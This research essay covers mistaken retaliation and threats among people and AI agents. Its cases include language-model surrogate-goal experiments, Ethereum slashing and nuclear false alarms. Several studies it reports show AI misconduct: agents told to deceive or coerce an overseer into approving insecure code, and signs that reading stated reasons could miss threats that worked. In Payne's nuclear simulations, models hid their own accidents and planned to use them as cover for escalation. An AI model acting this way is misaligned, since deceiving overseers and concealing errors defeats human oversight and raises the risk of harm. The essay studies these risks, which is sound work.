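Letting players see their partners' intentions raised cooperation to roughly the level of games without errors. Cooperation became common even in games where defection had been the best choice when intentions were hidden. Players also used simpler strategies, which suggests that players in the earlier experiment relied on longer memories partly to work out what their partners had meant.

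Visible intentions seem to have prevented most of the loss from quarrels over accidents, but none of the loss from the accidents themselves. When cooperation was worth 8 points, the best strategy's expected score was about 30 points per game with hidden intentions, 38 with visible ones and 44 without errors. The gap of about 6 points between the last two is what two players would lose to errors if they always tried to cooperate and never retaliated.

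Some people punished defections that they knew were accidental. When a partner's intention and move differed, players based their next move on the intention 82 per cent of the time. But when cooperation was worth only 3 points, about 15 per cent of players used a strategy that counted an accidental defection against the partner, retaliating after two bad rounds in a row. Rand and colleagues suggest that these players may have disliked earning less than their partner. Or they may have feared that a partner who had defected by accident would expect retaliation and start defecting on purpose. Software agents might expect the same thing, even without human resentment.

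In this experiment, the computer always displayed players' real intentions. Arechar, Dreber and colleagues (2017) removed that guarantee in *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good*. Their 312 participants played with the same error rate and the same chance of another round. About half also had to send their partner a message each round stating which move they had chosen, and they could lie. The others played without messages. Most messages were honest, although most senders lied at least occasionally.

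When cooperation was worth twice what it cost, unverified messages raised first-round cooperation from 47 to 60 per cent. When it was worth only one and a half times its cost, the messages lowered first-round cooperation from 39 to 28 per cent. At that same ratio, verified intentions had raised it from 54 to 75 per cent in Rand and colleagues' experiment. The players came from different universities and different years, so the sizes of the effects are not strictly comparable, but unverified disclosure lowered cooperation in the conditions where verified disclosure helped most.

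### From students to software

AI agents might avoid some of these losses. An agent without anger or spite has no reason to punish someone whose record is clean, and it can calculate a penalty instead of choosing one on impulse. If it spared people with clean records and calculated its penalties, the estimate of 28.5 points in Ambrus and Greiner's game would be a better guide than what the students earned. But that estimate also assumes that agents know the error rate. The experimenters told every participant how often mistakes occurred, whereas agents dealing with strangers may have to guess.

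Human leniency may be harder to copy, because it depends partly on other people not abusing it. In Fudenberg and colleagues' game, defecting in the first round and then playing tit-for-two-tats would have earned slightly more than any strategy in use. Nobody appears to have tried it in the treatment where cooperation was worth most. If everyone played tit-for-two-tats, alternating between defection and cooperation would also be profitable. Agents trained to maximise their earnings might well discover such strategies, and their counterparts would then have to be less forgiving.

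The stakes were also tiny. Participants in Fudenberg and colleagues' experiment took home $22 on average, including $10 for showing up, and a partner's defection cost a cooperating player at most about 27 cents in a round. With so little to lose, a player can wait for a second defection before deciding whether the first was deliberate, but an agent facing an attack that could disable it may not get that chance.

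## Experiments with language models that face or make threats

An agent that can't risk waiting for a second offence could instead try to redirect threats towards something harmless. A surrogate goal is an extra goal that someone gives an agent for this purpose. It is one kind of safe Pareto improvement, and researchers have begun to test it on language models.

In an example from *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Alice tells Bob's AI agent that she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob can prepare by making his agent care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending $100 on hostile advertising. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of getting her way. If the agent refuses and she follows through, she still loses $100, but Bob's business is unharmed.

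A surrogate goal makes threats carried out by mistake less destructive, but not rarer. If Alice had threatened to burn $500 instead of threatening to press her button, each threat she carried out by mistake would have destroyed $500 rather than $10,500.

If Bob's agent cares equally about both outcomes, Alice has no reason to prefer the harmless threat. DiGiovanni describes how Bob's agent could give her one by responding to a threat to burn $100 as it would to a threat to spend $110 on advertisements. Alice would then get the same chance of success from a cheaper threat. The discount also compensates her for the risk that the agent doesn't care about burnt money. Bob may also need to adopt the surrogate goal before he decides how much to demand in negotiations. Otherwise he would set his demands knowing that threats could no longer hurt him, and might demand more.

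Surrogate goals fit awkwardly with a policy of never giving in. An agent that refuses all threats already treats a threat to burn money the same way as a threat against something Bob actually values, and if Alice knows this, she makes neither. If she wrongly expects the agent to give in, the surrogate goal protects Bob only if she also believes that threatening to burn money would work at least as well as the other threat.

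### Teaching a model to treat two threats alike

To test surrogate goals, the researchers used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy a listing in its business directory. In one version, the company threatens to spread damaging rumours about him, and in another it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. A third version of each scenario contains a pointless threat, such as spending $100 on baking pineapple pizzas. The researchers asked each model for 20 answers per threat to estimate how often it would give in.

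They tried four methods of giving a model the surrogate goal:

- A simple prompt explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning trained GPT-3.5 to answer threats of burning money as it would answer the equivalent ordinary threats. The researchers used 69 scenarios for training and kept 32 for testing.
- A three-step method asked the model whether a scenario contained a threat to burn money, had it rewrite any such threat as an ordinary one, and then asked for a response to the rewritten version.
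- A variant of the three-step method used a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

The three-step method makes each request in a separate conversation, so the model sees only an ordinary threat when it decides whether to give in. A model that knew the threat was harmless to its user might be less willing to give in, and Alice would then go back to threatening real harm.

The main error measure is the squared difference between how often the model gives in to the surrogate threat after the change and how often it gave in to the ordinary threat before. An average squared error of 0.001 corresponds to a difference of about 3 percentage points. Small samples inflate this error. If a model gives in half the time, the squared difference between two sets of 20 answers will average 0.025 by chance alone. The researchers therefore subtracted an estimate of the chance variation, which makes some of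 their error estimates negative.

They also wrote 1,216 scenarios in which an agent could stop money from burning but nobody was making a threat. Some contained misleading language, such as a bush fire "threatening" a house full of cash. A model with a well-made surrogate goal should behave in these cases as it did before. The main results were:

| Method | Match between surrogate and ordinary threats | Typical change in behaviour when there was no threat |
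|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | Poor | Just over 5 points with written reasoning, over 10 without |
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9 points |
| Three steps | Nearly as good as fine-tuning | At most 1 to 5 points, depending on the model |

The three-step method therefore seems the best of these overall. When it detects no surrogate threat, it passes the original question on unchanged, so it has little effect on the model's other behavior. The simple prompt lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores on tests of general ability, apparently because the model refused to answer more often. With the three-step method, however, GPT-3.5 declined to rewrite so many threats that only 55 of the 101 scenarios produced valid answers.

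These experiments had no live threatener, so they show that a model can treat two threats alike, but not that another agent would notice this and choose the harmless one. The model's only options were to give in or refuse. A real target might respond to hostile advertisements by buying favourable ones, but there is no obvious equivalent response to a threat to burn money.

Agents may need people to set up such arrangements for them. DiGiovanni's informal impression is that current models mostly reason poorly about safe Pareto improvements, even when given plenty of background material.

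### Threats that threaten nothing

Some models tended never to give in to any threat. This would have made the main experiments trivial, so the researchers first rewrote the instructions to say that giving in is sometimes rational. The models' apparent refusal policy was therefore a default that a different prompt could change.

The models also gave in to pointless threats. Even strong models often gave in to these as frequently as to real threats, until the researchers told them to ignore threats that would not harm the user. The paper suggests that this comes from the models' training text. People rarely make pointless threats, so if someone in a story demands $100 and threatens to bake nine very salty loaves otherwise, the threatener probably knows why the target would hate that. A model that has learned to predict such stories may infer a harm that isn't there.

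Some models also took "burning money" to mean wasting it, so they gave in to threats to waste money in other ways. These mistakes about what a threat would do reward people for making threats that would not harm the target. The same weakness could lead an agent with a refusal policy to mistake a harmless remark for extortion and retaliate, but the experiments did not test retaliation.

The paper gives no rates for either habit. It appeared in April 2026 but tested 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, along with 2024 models such as Claude 3 Opus.

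### Threats between newer models

In a more recent test, Smith, Guo and colleagues (*Inter-Agent Influence*, 2026) had one model ask another, the overseer, to approve proposals. The overseer checked each proposal against a written policy. The proposals included insecure computer code and a flawed research report, and each contained grounds for rejection. The researchers told the first model to win approval by persuasion, deception or coercion. For coercion, it had tools that could disrupt the overseer's work or damage a named person's reputation or finances. The overseer received system alerts when the first model used these tools, which made its threats credible.

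Telling the agent to coerce raised the approval rate by about 6 percentage points, compared with 19 for persuasion and 31 for deception. Many agents told to make threats did not do so. In runs where the agent made threats and followed its other instructions, approval rose by about 15 points. That figure is probably too high, because those runs may have differed from the rest in other ways, and correcting for this lowers it to about 6. The overseers also had more chances to approve than in the baseline runs, which ended at the first decision.

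The overseers never gave a threat as their reason for approving. The threats may have had little to do with those approvals, or they may have influenced decisions that the overseers explained in other terms. If the threats did have an influence, an inspector who checked a refusal policy by reading an agent's stated reasons could miss the cases where the agent gave in.

In another test, two agents negotiated a meeting time for their users. Smith and colleagues found that threats won some concessions but also caused some negotiations to end without a meeting, so threateners gained little on average.

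### Models that read each other's programs

Refusal protects an agent better if others can see that it will refuse. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested how well language models can predict a program's behaviour from its code. The models were given 239 programs that people had written for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and had to say whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated.

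The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time when the researchers removed comments and disguised the programs' names. When they replaced every name with a random string, its accuracy fell only to 84 per cent, which suggests that it was following the logic rather than recognising familiar labels. Models did worse on programs that made random choices, which matters for extortion because the rule of giving in with a calculated probability depends on such a choice.

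These accuracy figures don't separate cooperative programs mistaken for uncooperative ones from the reverse. If both errors were equally common, a reader with 88 per cent accuracy would flag 88 per cent of uncooperative programs and 12 per cent of cooperative ones. By the formula for repeated dealings, using this evidence to deter a gain of 1 would make an honest agent lose about 0.16 per dealing, or about 0.23 at 84 per cent accuracy. The people who wrote these programs were also not trying to fool a language model.

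Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had copies of one model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. Each match had ten stages, and before each new stage, each side could read the program its opponent had used in the previous one. The programs could also read each other while they ran. Some agents had instructions only to maximise their own score. Others had to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and a third group could deceive whenever it helped.

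The researchers used another model to classify the resulting tactics. The cooperative agents mostly wrote defences against their opponents' tactics, and sometimes copied their opponents' code. The deceptive agents attempted exploitation most often and were the only ones to use feints often. Yet they did not substantially outscore their opponents, and the cooperative agents lost only moderately to the deceptive ones.

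The researchers calculated which types of agent would spread if those that earned more became more common, and the result depended on the game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both an all-cooperative and an all-deceptive population were stable. In the other game, where players collected coins on a grid and could hurt their opponent by taking coins of the opponent's colour, agents that maximised their own score took over. The ability to read programs was therefore not enough to ensure that cooperation would spread.

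The programs inspected their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they moved towards simple strategies based on past moves, such as variants of tit-for-tat. The agents still responded to each other, since the classifier labelled only about 10 per cent of later programs as independent of the opponent's previous program.

Language models are useful for reading code partly because exact verification is impossible in general. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* that no procedure can determine how every possible program will behave. Language models can also tolerate trivial differences in code, which a program like CliqueBot cannot, but they are sometimes wrong about what a program will do.

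Neural networks are even harder for agents to read, so both research groups had models write short programs to play the game. An agent that uses a language model directly to make decisions has no such program for others to read.

### Accidents in simulated nuclear crises

Payne's simulations come closer to the problem of mistaken retaliation. The 21 games between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lasted 329 turns in total. On each turn, both sides announced an intended action and then secretly chose their actual one, which could differ from the announced one. The options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

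Accidents could happen only when a side chose a nuclear-level action, the mildest of which was announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. The chance of an accident was 5, 10 or 15 per cent, depending on whether the model had rated the risk of miscalculation as low, medium or high. An accident made the action one to three steps harsher.

There were 46 accidents in all. Most games had at least one, but that doesn't require a high error rate. If each side takes ten nuclear-level actions, each with a 10 per cent chance of an accident, the chance of at least one accident is 88 per cent. In the tournament, GPT-5.2 launched two all-out attacks by accident and Gemini launched one deliberately.

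The simulation told models about their own accidents and prompted them to consider telling the other side, but none did. Some instead planned to exploit the confusion. Claude reasoned that an accident "may actually provide cover for this deliberate nuclear posturing", and GPT-5.2 saw a chance to look dangerously unpredictable. Disclosure might not have helped, since the opponent could not have verified it.

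Opponents treated the accidents as deliberate. After one of Claude's accidents, GPT-5.2 wrote that its opponent had a "consistent escalation bias". Payne compares this to the human tendency to explain other people's behaviour by their character rather than their circumstances. The paper gives examples of opponents reacting this way but doesn't count how often they considered the possibility of an accident and dismissed it.

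The models had good reason to suspect intent. When Claude's actions were in the middle of the scale, from just below a nuclear demonstration to a limited nuclear strike, 70 per cent of them were harsher than it had announced, and an accident looked the same to its opponent. The simulation also encouraged suspicion by listing each side's largest departures from its announcements as "significant past deceptions". An accident large enough to make the list could influence the opponent for ten turns or more. Fudenberg and colleagues' human players, by contrast, knew how often the computer reversed moves, and most of them forgave a first defection. A version of Payne's simulation that used neutral labels, and in which the models were told the accident rate, would be a fairer test of whether they can be as patient as those players.

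Most threats did not make the opponent back down. The opponent moved less aggressively on the next turn after 27 per cent of the 285 explicit conditional threats. After a model used nuclear weapons, the opponent de-escalated 14 per cent of the time according to the paper's appendix, or 18 per cent according to its main text. A failed threat still does damage if the threatener carries it out.

### When an agent departs from its policy

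In all these experiments, what an agent does at run time can differ from the policy it was given. Some agents that Smith and colleagues told to make threats never did, and some told only to persuade also made false claims. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish an agent's ability to do something from its reliability in doing it. They warn that agents based on language models can lose track of a task in long contexts and respond differently after small changes in wording.

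Time pressure can also change how an agent behaves. In Payne's games without a deadline, GPT-5.2's average action was about as severe as a full conventional assault. In games with a deadline, it was more severe than moving tactical nuclear weapons to the front. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the deadlines may not explain the whole change. But a developer who had tested GPT-5.2 only in the open-ended games would have badly underestimated how severe its actions would be in the games with deadlines.

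Even rare lapses can undermine a refusal policy when a threat is cheap to carry out and the demand is large. Suppose that Bob's departure from the market is worth $10,000 to Alice, and the hostile advertisements still cost her $100. Threatening him is profitable if his agent gives in more than about 1 per cent of the time. If the agent is meant to always refuse but gives in 2 per cent of the time, Alice gains about $100 per threat on average, even though she has to run the advertisements in the other 98 per cent of cases. An agent that almost always refuses can therefore have far more threats carried out against it than one that always refuses, because its few lapses make it worth threatening.

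Ordinary tests would easily miss such lapses. An agent that gives in 2 per cent of the time has a 67 per cent chance of refusing every time in 20 trials. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 1 per cent, a tester would need about 300 trials with no lapses, and the result would apply only to threats and conditions like those tested.

No experiment described here measured how often agents with refusal policies harm each other by mistake. To measure this, researchers would have to give agents on both sides such policies and the means to do damage, then count the threats and punishments carried out because of the agents' own errors. Payne's models had the means but no refusal policy, and the simulation set the accident rate. The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test current models in increasingly realistic negotiations, possibly including Payne's simulation, but mainly to learn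 whether models make commitments that rule out safe Pareto improvements, not how often they carry out threats by mistake.

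## Records of automatic penalties and nuclear false alarms

Some real systems have punished innocent parties, or nearly done so, often enough to leave a record. Ethereum, a blockchain (a shared ledger that many independent computers keep in agreement), automatically destroys part of an operator's deposit when the operator's software signs contradictory messages. Nuclear early-warning alarms can lead to far more destructive punishment, but only if people act on them. Both systems have a standing deterrent that can be triggered by mistake, though neither relies on AI agents that choose their own policies.

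### How Ethereum punishes contradiction

Ethereum operators run programs called validators, which propose new blocks of transactions and vote on which blocks to accept. An ordinary validator has a deposit of 32 ether (ETH), Ethereum's currency. The penalty for self-contradiction is called slashing, and eth2book's *Part 2*, from Benjamin Edgington's online guide to Ethereum, explains the rule. It applies when a validator proposes two different blocks for the same place in the chain or casts votes that conflict. An attacker trying to reverse settled transactions would need many validators to do this. Under the current version of the rule:

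1. A validator signs two contradictory messages. The signatures prove that both came from the same validator.
2. Another validator puts the pair into a block as evidence and earns a small reward.
3. The code immediately takes 1/4096 of the offender's deposit, or about 0.008 ETH out of 32, and begins to expel the validator.
4. The rest of the deposit stays locked for about 36 days. The offender pays small penalties for not voting during this time, which the staking company Figment, in *Beyond the Basics*, puts at about 0.05 ETH in total.
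5. After 18 days, the code takes a further share of the deposit. This share is three times the fraction of all deposits that belonged to validators slashed in the 18 days before and after the offence.

The last penalty grows with the number of offenders because one validator that contradicts itself poses little danger, whereas many doing so at once could be an attack. Reversing settled transactions takes validators with at least a third of all deposits, and at that point the penalty takes everything they have. With 38.6 million ETH deposited, the total reported by CryptoNinjas in *Ethereum Validator Exit Queue Hits 439K ETH After DeFi Exploit Sparks Rush*, the formula gives:

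| Share of deposits slashed together | Further loss for each offender | Total further loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.003% (40 ordinary validators) | 0.01% | 0.1 ETH |
| 1% | 3% | 11,600 ETH |
| 10% | 30% | 1.2 million ETH |
| One third | 100% | 12.9 million ETH |

If ten times as many validators offend, they lose a hundred times as much in total. The code can't distinguish an attack from a fault in a widely used program, so if a fault made a tenth of validators contradict themselves, their innocent operators would lose 30 per cent of their deposits. AI agents that enforced a similar rule on one another would run the same risk if many of them used the same model.

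### Who gets slashed

*Ethereum Proof-of-Stake Consensus Layer* counted 248 slashings from the system's launch in December 2020 to 15 May 2023. The 2023 study also found that the network identified 81 per cent of the violations within ten slots, or two minutes. By June 2026, Rated's *Slashings* page listed 573 slashings in 151 events.

By spring 2026, there had been about one slashing for every 1,600 of Ethereum's more than 900,000 active validators. The share of all validators ever slashed is smaller, because many validators have left the network. Slashings have averaged about 100 a year, which at the network's current size is an annual risk of roughly 1 in 9,000 per validator.

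Almost none of the slashed operators seem to have been attackers. According to Edgington's eth2book, all but one of the slashings apparently happened because an operator ran the same validator on two machines at once, perhaps to keep it online if one machine failed. The exception was an attack on a relay, a service that passes blocks to validators. If this is still true, misconfiguration accounts for more than 99 per cent of cases. However, this figure relies on Edgington's judgement, not a case-by-case survey.

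A deterrent that works leaves few attackers to punish, so most of its penalties fall on people who made mistakes, as in Green and Porter's price wars. That pattern doesn't show that the rule is bad.

Reading the rule didn't protect these operators, because their errors were in execution. Their machines sent contradictory messages that the operators had no reason to send. *Commitment Attacks on Ethereum's Reward Mechanism* (2024) defines the formal standard for such systems, accountable safety, as a requirement that the evidence after a safety failure identify some minimum number of violators and almost never an honest validator. But a validator counts as honest only if it follows the protocol, so Ethereum can meet the standard while mostly punishing people who meant no harm.

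### Forty validators in one day

On 10 September 2025, Ethereum slashed 40 validators that used SSV Network, a service that splits the work of running a validator among several operators. According to SSV Network's *Post-Mortem* (2025), the network's monitors detected the slashing of one validator at 11:51 UTC and of 39 more, all belonging to the staking company Ankr, at 13:17. SSV contacted Ankr at 13:38, and Ankr shut down the affected operators seven minutes later, too late to prevent the slashing.

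Ankr confirmed the cause at 15:44. During maintenance, it had mistakenly started a parallel copy of the validators outside SSV's system, so the original and the copy were signing with the same keys. When SSV published its account, it had not identified what went wrong with the single validator, because its logs showed only one of the two conflicting signatures. EthStaker's *Mass Slashing Event 10 Sep 2025* (2025) also attributes the event to operator error rather than faulty software.

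In *Ethereum slashing wipes funds of 40 validators punished for double-signing*, CryptoSlate reports that one validator lost 0.3 ETH, then worth about $1,300, and estimates that all 40 may have lost over $52,000. Under the current rule, a validator with a 32 ETH deposit would lose about 0.06 ETH, or $250, including the penalties for not voting, and 40 such validators would lose about $10,000.

Operators cannot get slashed coins back, because the code allows no override or appeal, according to *Ethereum Slashing Explained*, which is written for institutional investors. Ethereum destroys these coins, which makes everyone else's slightly scarcer. Much of the operator's loss is therefore a gain spread among other holders, as with a fine, although the work of repairing and replacing validators is a real cost.

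Slashings have continued in 2026. In the six months to June, Rated recorded 27, including six at one operator with about 4,600 validators.

Most ordinary breakdowns don't lead to slashing. On 28 April 2026, a corrupted database stopped a group of validators from voting. The operator estimated the missed rewards at 0.98 ETH in *Execution Layer Data Corruption Incident* (2026), but the network slashed nobody. A broken machine usually just stops voting, and Ethereum imposes only a small penalty for that. It slashes validators for signing contradictory messages, which a breakdown rarely causes on its own. Acting only on the most incriminating evidence keeps the likelihood ratio high. Operators undermine this safeguard when they run a second machine to avoid the small penalty for missed votes, because the two machines can sign messages that contradict each other.

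Ethereum's developers also reduced the penalty for isolated mistakes in a 2025 upgrade. The immediate penalty had been 1/32 of the deposit, or 1 ETH. Edgington had called this unduly harsh, since in practice it mainly punished small operators for setting up their machines badly. The upgrade cut it by a factor of 128 but kept the penalty that grows with the number of offenders, so if a third of validators attacked, they would still lose their entire deposits.

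### November 1979: a test that looked like an attack

Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation. In the late 1970s, American war plans came to include an option, called launch under attack, to retaliate before incoming missiles had landed. Without it, a surprise strike might destroy America's land-based missiles in their silos. But to use it, the president might have to decide on the evidence of sensors and computers alone.

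On 9 November 1979, computers at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, wrongly showed a mass missile attack on the United States because data from a simulated attack had entered the live warning system. The same display appeared at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles.

Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), a note by a White House aide, forwarded a memo about the incident from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter. According to the memo, the display showed over 200 missiles on their way from submarines. But officers at the other command posts received some data directly from the sensors, and within 60 seconds they noticed that something was wrong. The satellites were working and had detected no launches, and the radars detected no missiles. A conference of officers judged in less than six minutes that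 the attack was not real, though the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives the time as eight minutes.

Fighters had taken off by then, and so had the president's airborne command post, without the president aboard. Brown wrote that no nuclear forces went on higher alert, but Wright (2015) reports in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that missile crews went on higher alert and bomber crews went to their planes.

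The best-known story about the alarm comes from the memoirs of Robert Gates, a former defense secretary, and appears in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, was woken at three in the morning by a call reporting 250 Soviet missiles. He knew the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation, and he waited for confirmation. A second call raised the number to 2,200. One minute before he planned to telephone Carter, he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed no launches. The Archive dates this to November 1979, but the hour and the figure of 2,200 fit a later alarm at least as well. That alarm began at 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, when a faulty chip replaced zeros with 2s in messages about missile launches.

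NORAD never established exactly what went wrong in November. Its commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that tests had failed to reproduce the fault. Brown nevertheless told Carter that new restrictions on connecting the test computer had made a recurrence impossible. Four months later, test data entered the system as real data on two consecutive days. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) attributes one case to a computer that treated a simulated target as real and the other to a switch in the wrong position. Officers supervising both tests caught the errors at once.

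The June 1980 alarm had yet another cause, a faulty computer chip. NORAD constantly tested its lines to the other command posts by sending messages in the format of an attack report, with zeros for the number of missiles. The faulty chip turned these routine tests into reports of an attack. Bomber crews started their engines before officers noticed that the sensors showed no missiles and that different command posts were receiving different numbers.

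NORAD then removed the mention of missiles from its routine message. Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's warnings with data directly from the sensors before alerting the bombers. NORAD also acquired a separate facility for testing software away from the live system. Congressional auditors expected this to prevent a repeat of the November 1979 false alarm (GAO, *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, 1981).

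### September 1983: five missiles

On 1 September 1983, a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people aboard. Soviet forces had been tracking an American reconnaissance plane nearby and confused the two. The pilot reported flashing lights on the aircraft, but nobody on the ground took this as a reason to call off the attack. Chatham House, a British research institute, describes the shooting as part of the background to a nuclear false alarm less than four weeks later.

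Early on 26 September, Soviet satellites reported one missile launch from the United States, then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had to tell his superiors whether the warning was real. Other satellites agreed with the first, and the system gave its report the highest reliability rating. Petrov found this suspicious because he thought the system should not have been able to reach that rating under the conditions. Bad weather prevented a visual check, and he had no radar confirmation.

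He later put the odds of a real attack at 50/50, but at the time he reported a false alarm. He thought the Americans would not start a nuclear war with only five missiles, all from one base. He also knew the satellite system was unreliable and had been rushed into service. Sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the alarm.

With even odds that the alarm was real, Petrov had to decide what to report by comparing the harm each possible error could do. Reporting an attack that wasn't happening could have contributed to an unprovoked nuclear strike. If he had wrongly dismissed a real attack by five missiles, the Soviet Union would still have had most of its arsenal to retaliate with.

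There were safeguards besides Petrov's report. Soviet policy is thought to have been to wait for evidence of an actual attack rather than launch on a warning alone, which would have allowed an estimated 8 to 15 minutes for checks. Petrov's superiors would also have had to consult the general staff and the Soviet leader. Some historians think the warning may have reached the general staff automatically, in which case his role was to advise them whether to believe it. But he was on duty only because a colleague was ill, and he told the BBC that any of his fellow officers would have reported an attack, according to Sweeney.

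In 1979, independent sensors quickly showed that the display was false. In 1983, the satellites' false readings agreed with one another because all the satellites detected missiles in the same way, so more detectors of the same type might not have helped.

### How often false alarms happened

The best figures come from two US senators, Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. They counted the conferences that American officers held to evaluate warnings. Each warning could pass through up to three stages:

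| Stage | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display conference, for a possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment conference, with senior officers | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack conference, with the president | 0 | 0 |

Officers also held 3,703 routine display conferences over the same 18 months for events that didn't seem threatening. They evaluated a possible threat about twice a week, and four warnings reached senior officers, about one every four and a half months. Those four came from the test data of November 1979, the faulty chip of June 1980, a falling rocket body that a radar mistook for a missile, and a Soviet training exercise in which one missile at first seemed to be heading for the United States.

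The count covers only 18 months and one country, and many of the display conferences dealt with signals that officers could quickly explain. Computer and communications errors are harder to count, because NORAD kept no records of them before June 1980. Its spokesmen thought such errors happened two or three times a year.

Even an alarm that officers dismiss can be dangerous if it coincides with another event. The Soviet exercise took place on 15 March 1980, nine days after the second of that month's test-data errors. The political scientist Scott Sagan has argued that a false alert during a Soviet missile test or a political crisis could have provoked a stronger American reaction. Soviet officers might also have seen an American alert and raised their own. When journalists asked about this possibility, a US defence official would say only that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as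 the American ones.

### Comparing the safeguards

| | Ethereum slashing | Nuclear retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | About 100 slashings a year, nearly all for mistakes | 147 possible threats evaluated in 18 months, none of them an attack |
| Damage per error | Usually hundreds or thousands of dollars, but whole deposits in a mass failure | So far only unnecessary alerts, but potentially a nuclear war |
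| Time for checking | None before expulsion begins, 18 days before the penalty for mass failures | Minutes |
| Reversal | No appeal | Crews can stand down, but nobody can recall a missile after launch |

Ethereum's detector almost never misreads what a validator signed, so it can work without human judgement as long as an isolated penalty is small. Nuclear early-warning sensors often pick up harmless events, and people have so far kept those errors from leading to punishment. Automating the decision to retaliate would remove that protection unless the automatic system checked the evidence at least as well as people do.

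Neither system makes full use of delay. Ethereum waits 18 days before imposing what can be its largest penalty, but only to count other offenders. An operator can't use the time to show that a software fault was to blame. In the nuclear case, the shortage of time is partly a choice. Wright argues that the United States doesn't need to launch its land-based missiles quickly, because even if it lost all 450 of them, it would still have more than 1,000 warheads on submarines. A country that can still retaliate after an attack can wait until it is sure that one has happened.

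### Disasters that leave no record

In 1960, an American radar in Greenland mistook echoes from the moon for an attack. No country has launched nuclear weapons because of a false warning in the 66 years since. In an ordinary safety record, 66 years without a failure would rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, a constant risk above about 4.5 per cent a year.

But the absence of a disaster is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because a disaster could have destroyed the archives and most of the people who would have studied them. If 1,000 worlds each ran a 2 per cent risk of such a disaster every year, about 260 would be left after 66 years, and historians in all 260 would find a perfect record. If the risk were 0.1 per cent, about 940 worlds would be left, and their historians would find the same thing. A nuclear war might leave many survivors, which makes this selection effect smaller,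 but they would be unlikely to have comparable records of what had caused it.

The risk of disaster is the frequency of serious false alarms multiplied by the chance that every safeguard fails. With 2.5 such alarms a year, the risk is 0.25 per cent a year if the safeguards fail once in 1,000 times, and 2.5 per cent if they fail once in 100. American records of near misses give a rough idea of the frequency but hardly constrain the chance of failure. Even the frequency is uncertain, since 18 months without a missile attack conference is statistically compatible with an average of up to two a year.

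Secrecy also makes the records less complete. The Soviet government kept the 1983 alarm secret, and the public learned of it only in the 1990s. A minor American alert of 28 May 1980 became public only in 2012. In 2022 the National Security Archive published more documents on the falling rocket body of October 1979 in *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call*. They show that the White House aide who took the call believed he might have four or five minutes before a missile struck.

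Ethereum's public records would probably survive a mass slashing, but they don't yet contain one. The largest event so far hit 77 validators, less than 0.01 per cent of the current number. The small losses to date are therefore weak evidence of what would happen if a software fault affected a tenth of the network.

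## How much of the future's value could be lost

Past losses are a poor guide to what mistaken threats could destroy if AI agents controlled the resources of whole galaxies. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill imagine groups with different values sharing such a future. They argue that even a small risk that some groups carry out threats could eliminate much of the future's expected value.

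Their hopes for that future rest largely on trade. Suppose most people want a comfortable society much like today's, while a minority wants to fill as much of space as possible with happy beings. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the minority takes every other galaxy within reach, both get nearly everything they want.

Threats could spoil such bargains. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless he hands over resources. He might give in, and she would spend the resources on things he considers worthless, or he might refuse and she would carry out the threat. Either way, Bob will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without Alice.

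Moorhouse and MacAskill worry that people with the correct moral view may be less likely to threaten others, and could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat. Refusing to give in prevents this loss, but a threatener who wrongly expects them to give in may still carry out the threat.

Moorhouse and MacAskill say they have not looked into threats in much depth, despite the subject's importance. They add that little has been published on it, partly because learning about threats can make people more likely to use them.

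### What a small share of harm would cost

Let extinction have a value of 0 and the best achievable future a value of 1. Suppose a share s of all resources goes into carrying out threats, and each unit spent this way does w times as much harm as a well-used unit does good. If everything else does as much good as possible, the value that remains is

(1 − s) − ws.

The table gives this value for some invented values of s and w.

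| Share of resources in executed threats (s) | w = 1 | w = 9 | w = 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.80 | 0 | −9 |

The remaining value reaches zero when s is 1/(1 + w). A footnote to *Convergence and Compromise* makes the same point with s at 1 per cent. If good and bad weigh equally, even the worst threats reduce the future's value by only 2 percentage points, but if bad weighs 100 times as much as good, the future is worse than extinction.

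The size of s depends on how many threats and punishments there are, how often they go off by mistake, and how much each one uses up. Suppose agents keep 1 per cent of all resources ready for punishing one another, and mistakes set off a thousandth of that. Then s is 0.001 per cent, and even with w at 99 the loss is only 0.1 per cent of the future's value. Mistakes would ruin the future only if detectors were far less reliable or agents committed far more resources to punishment.

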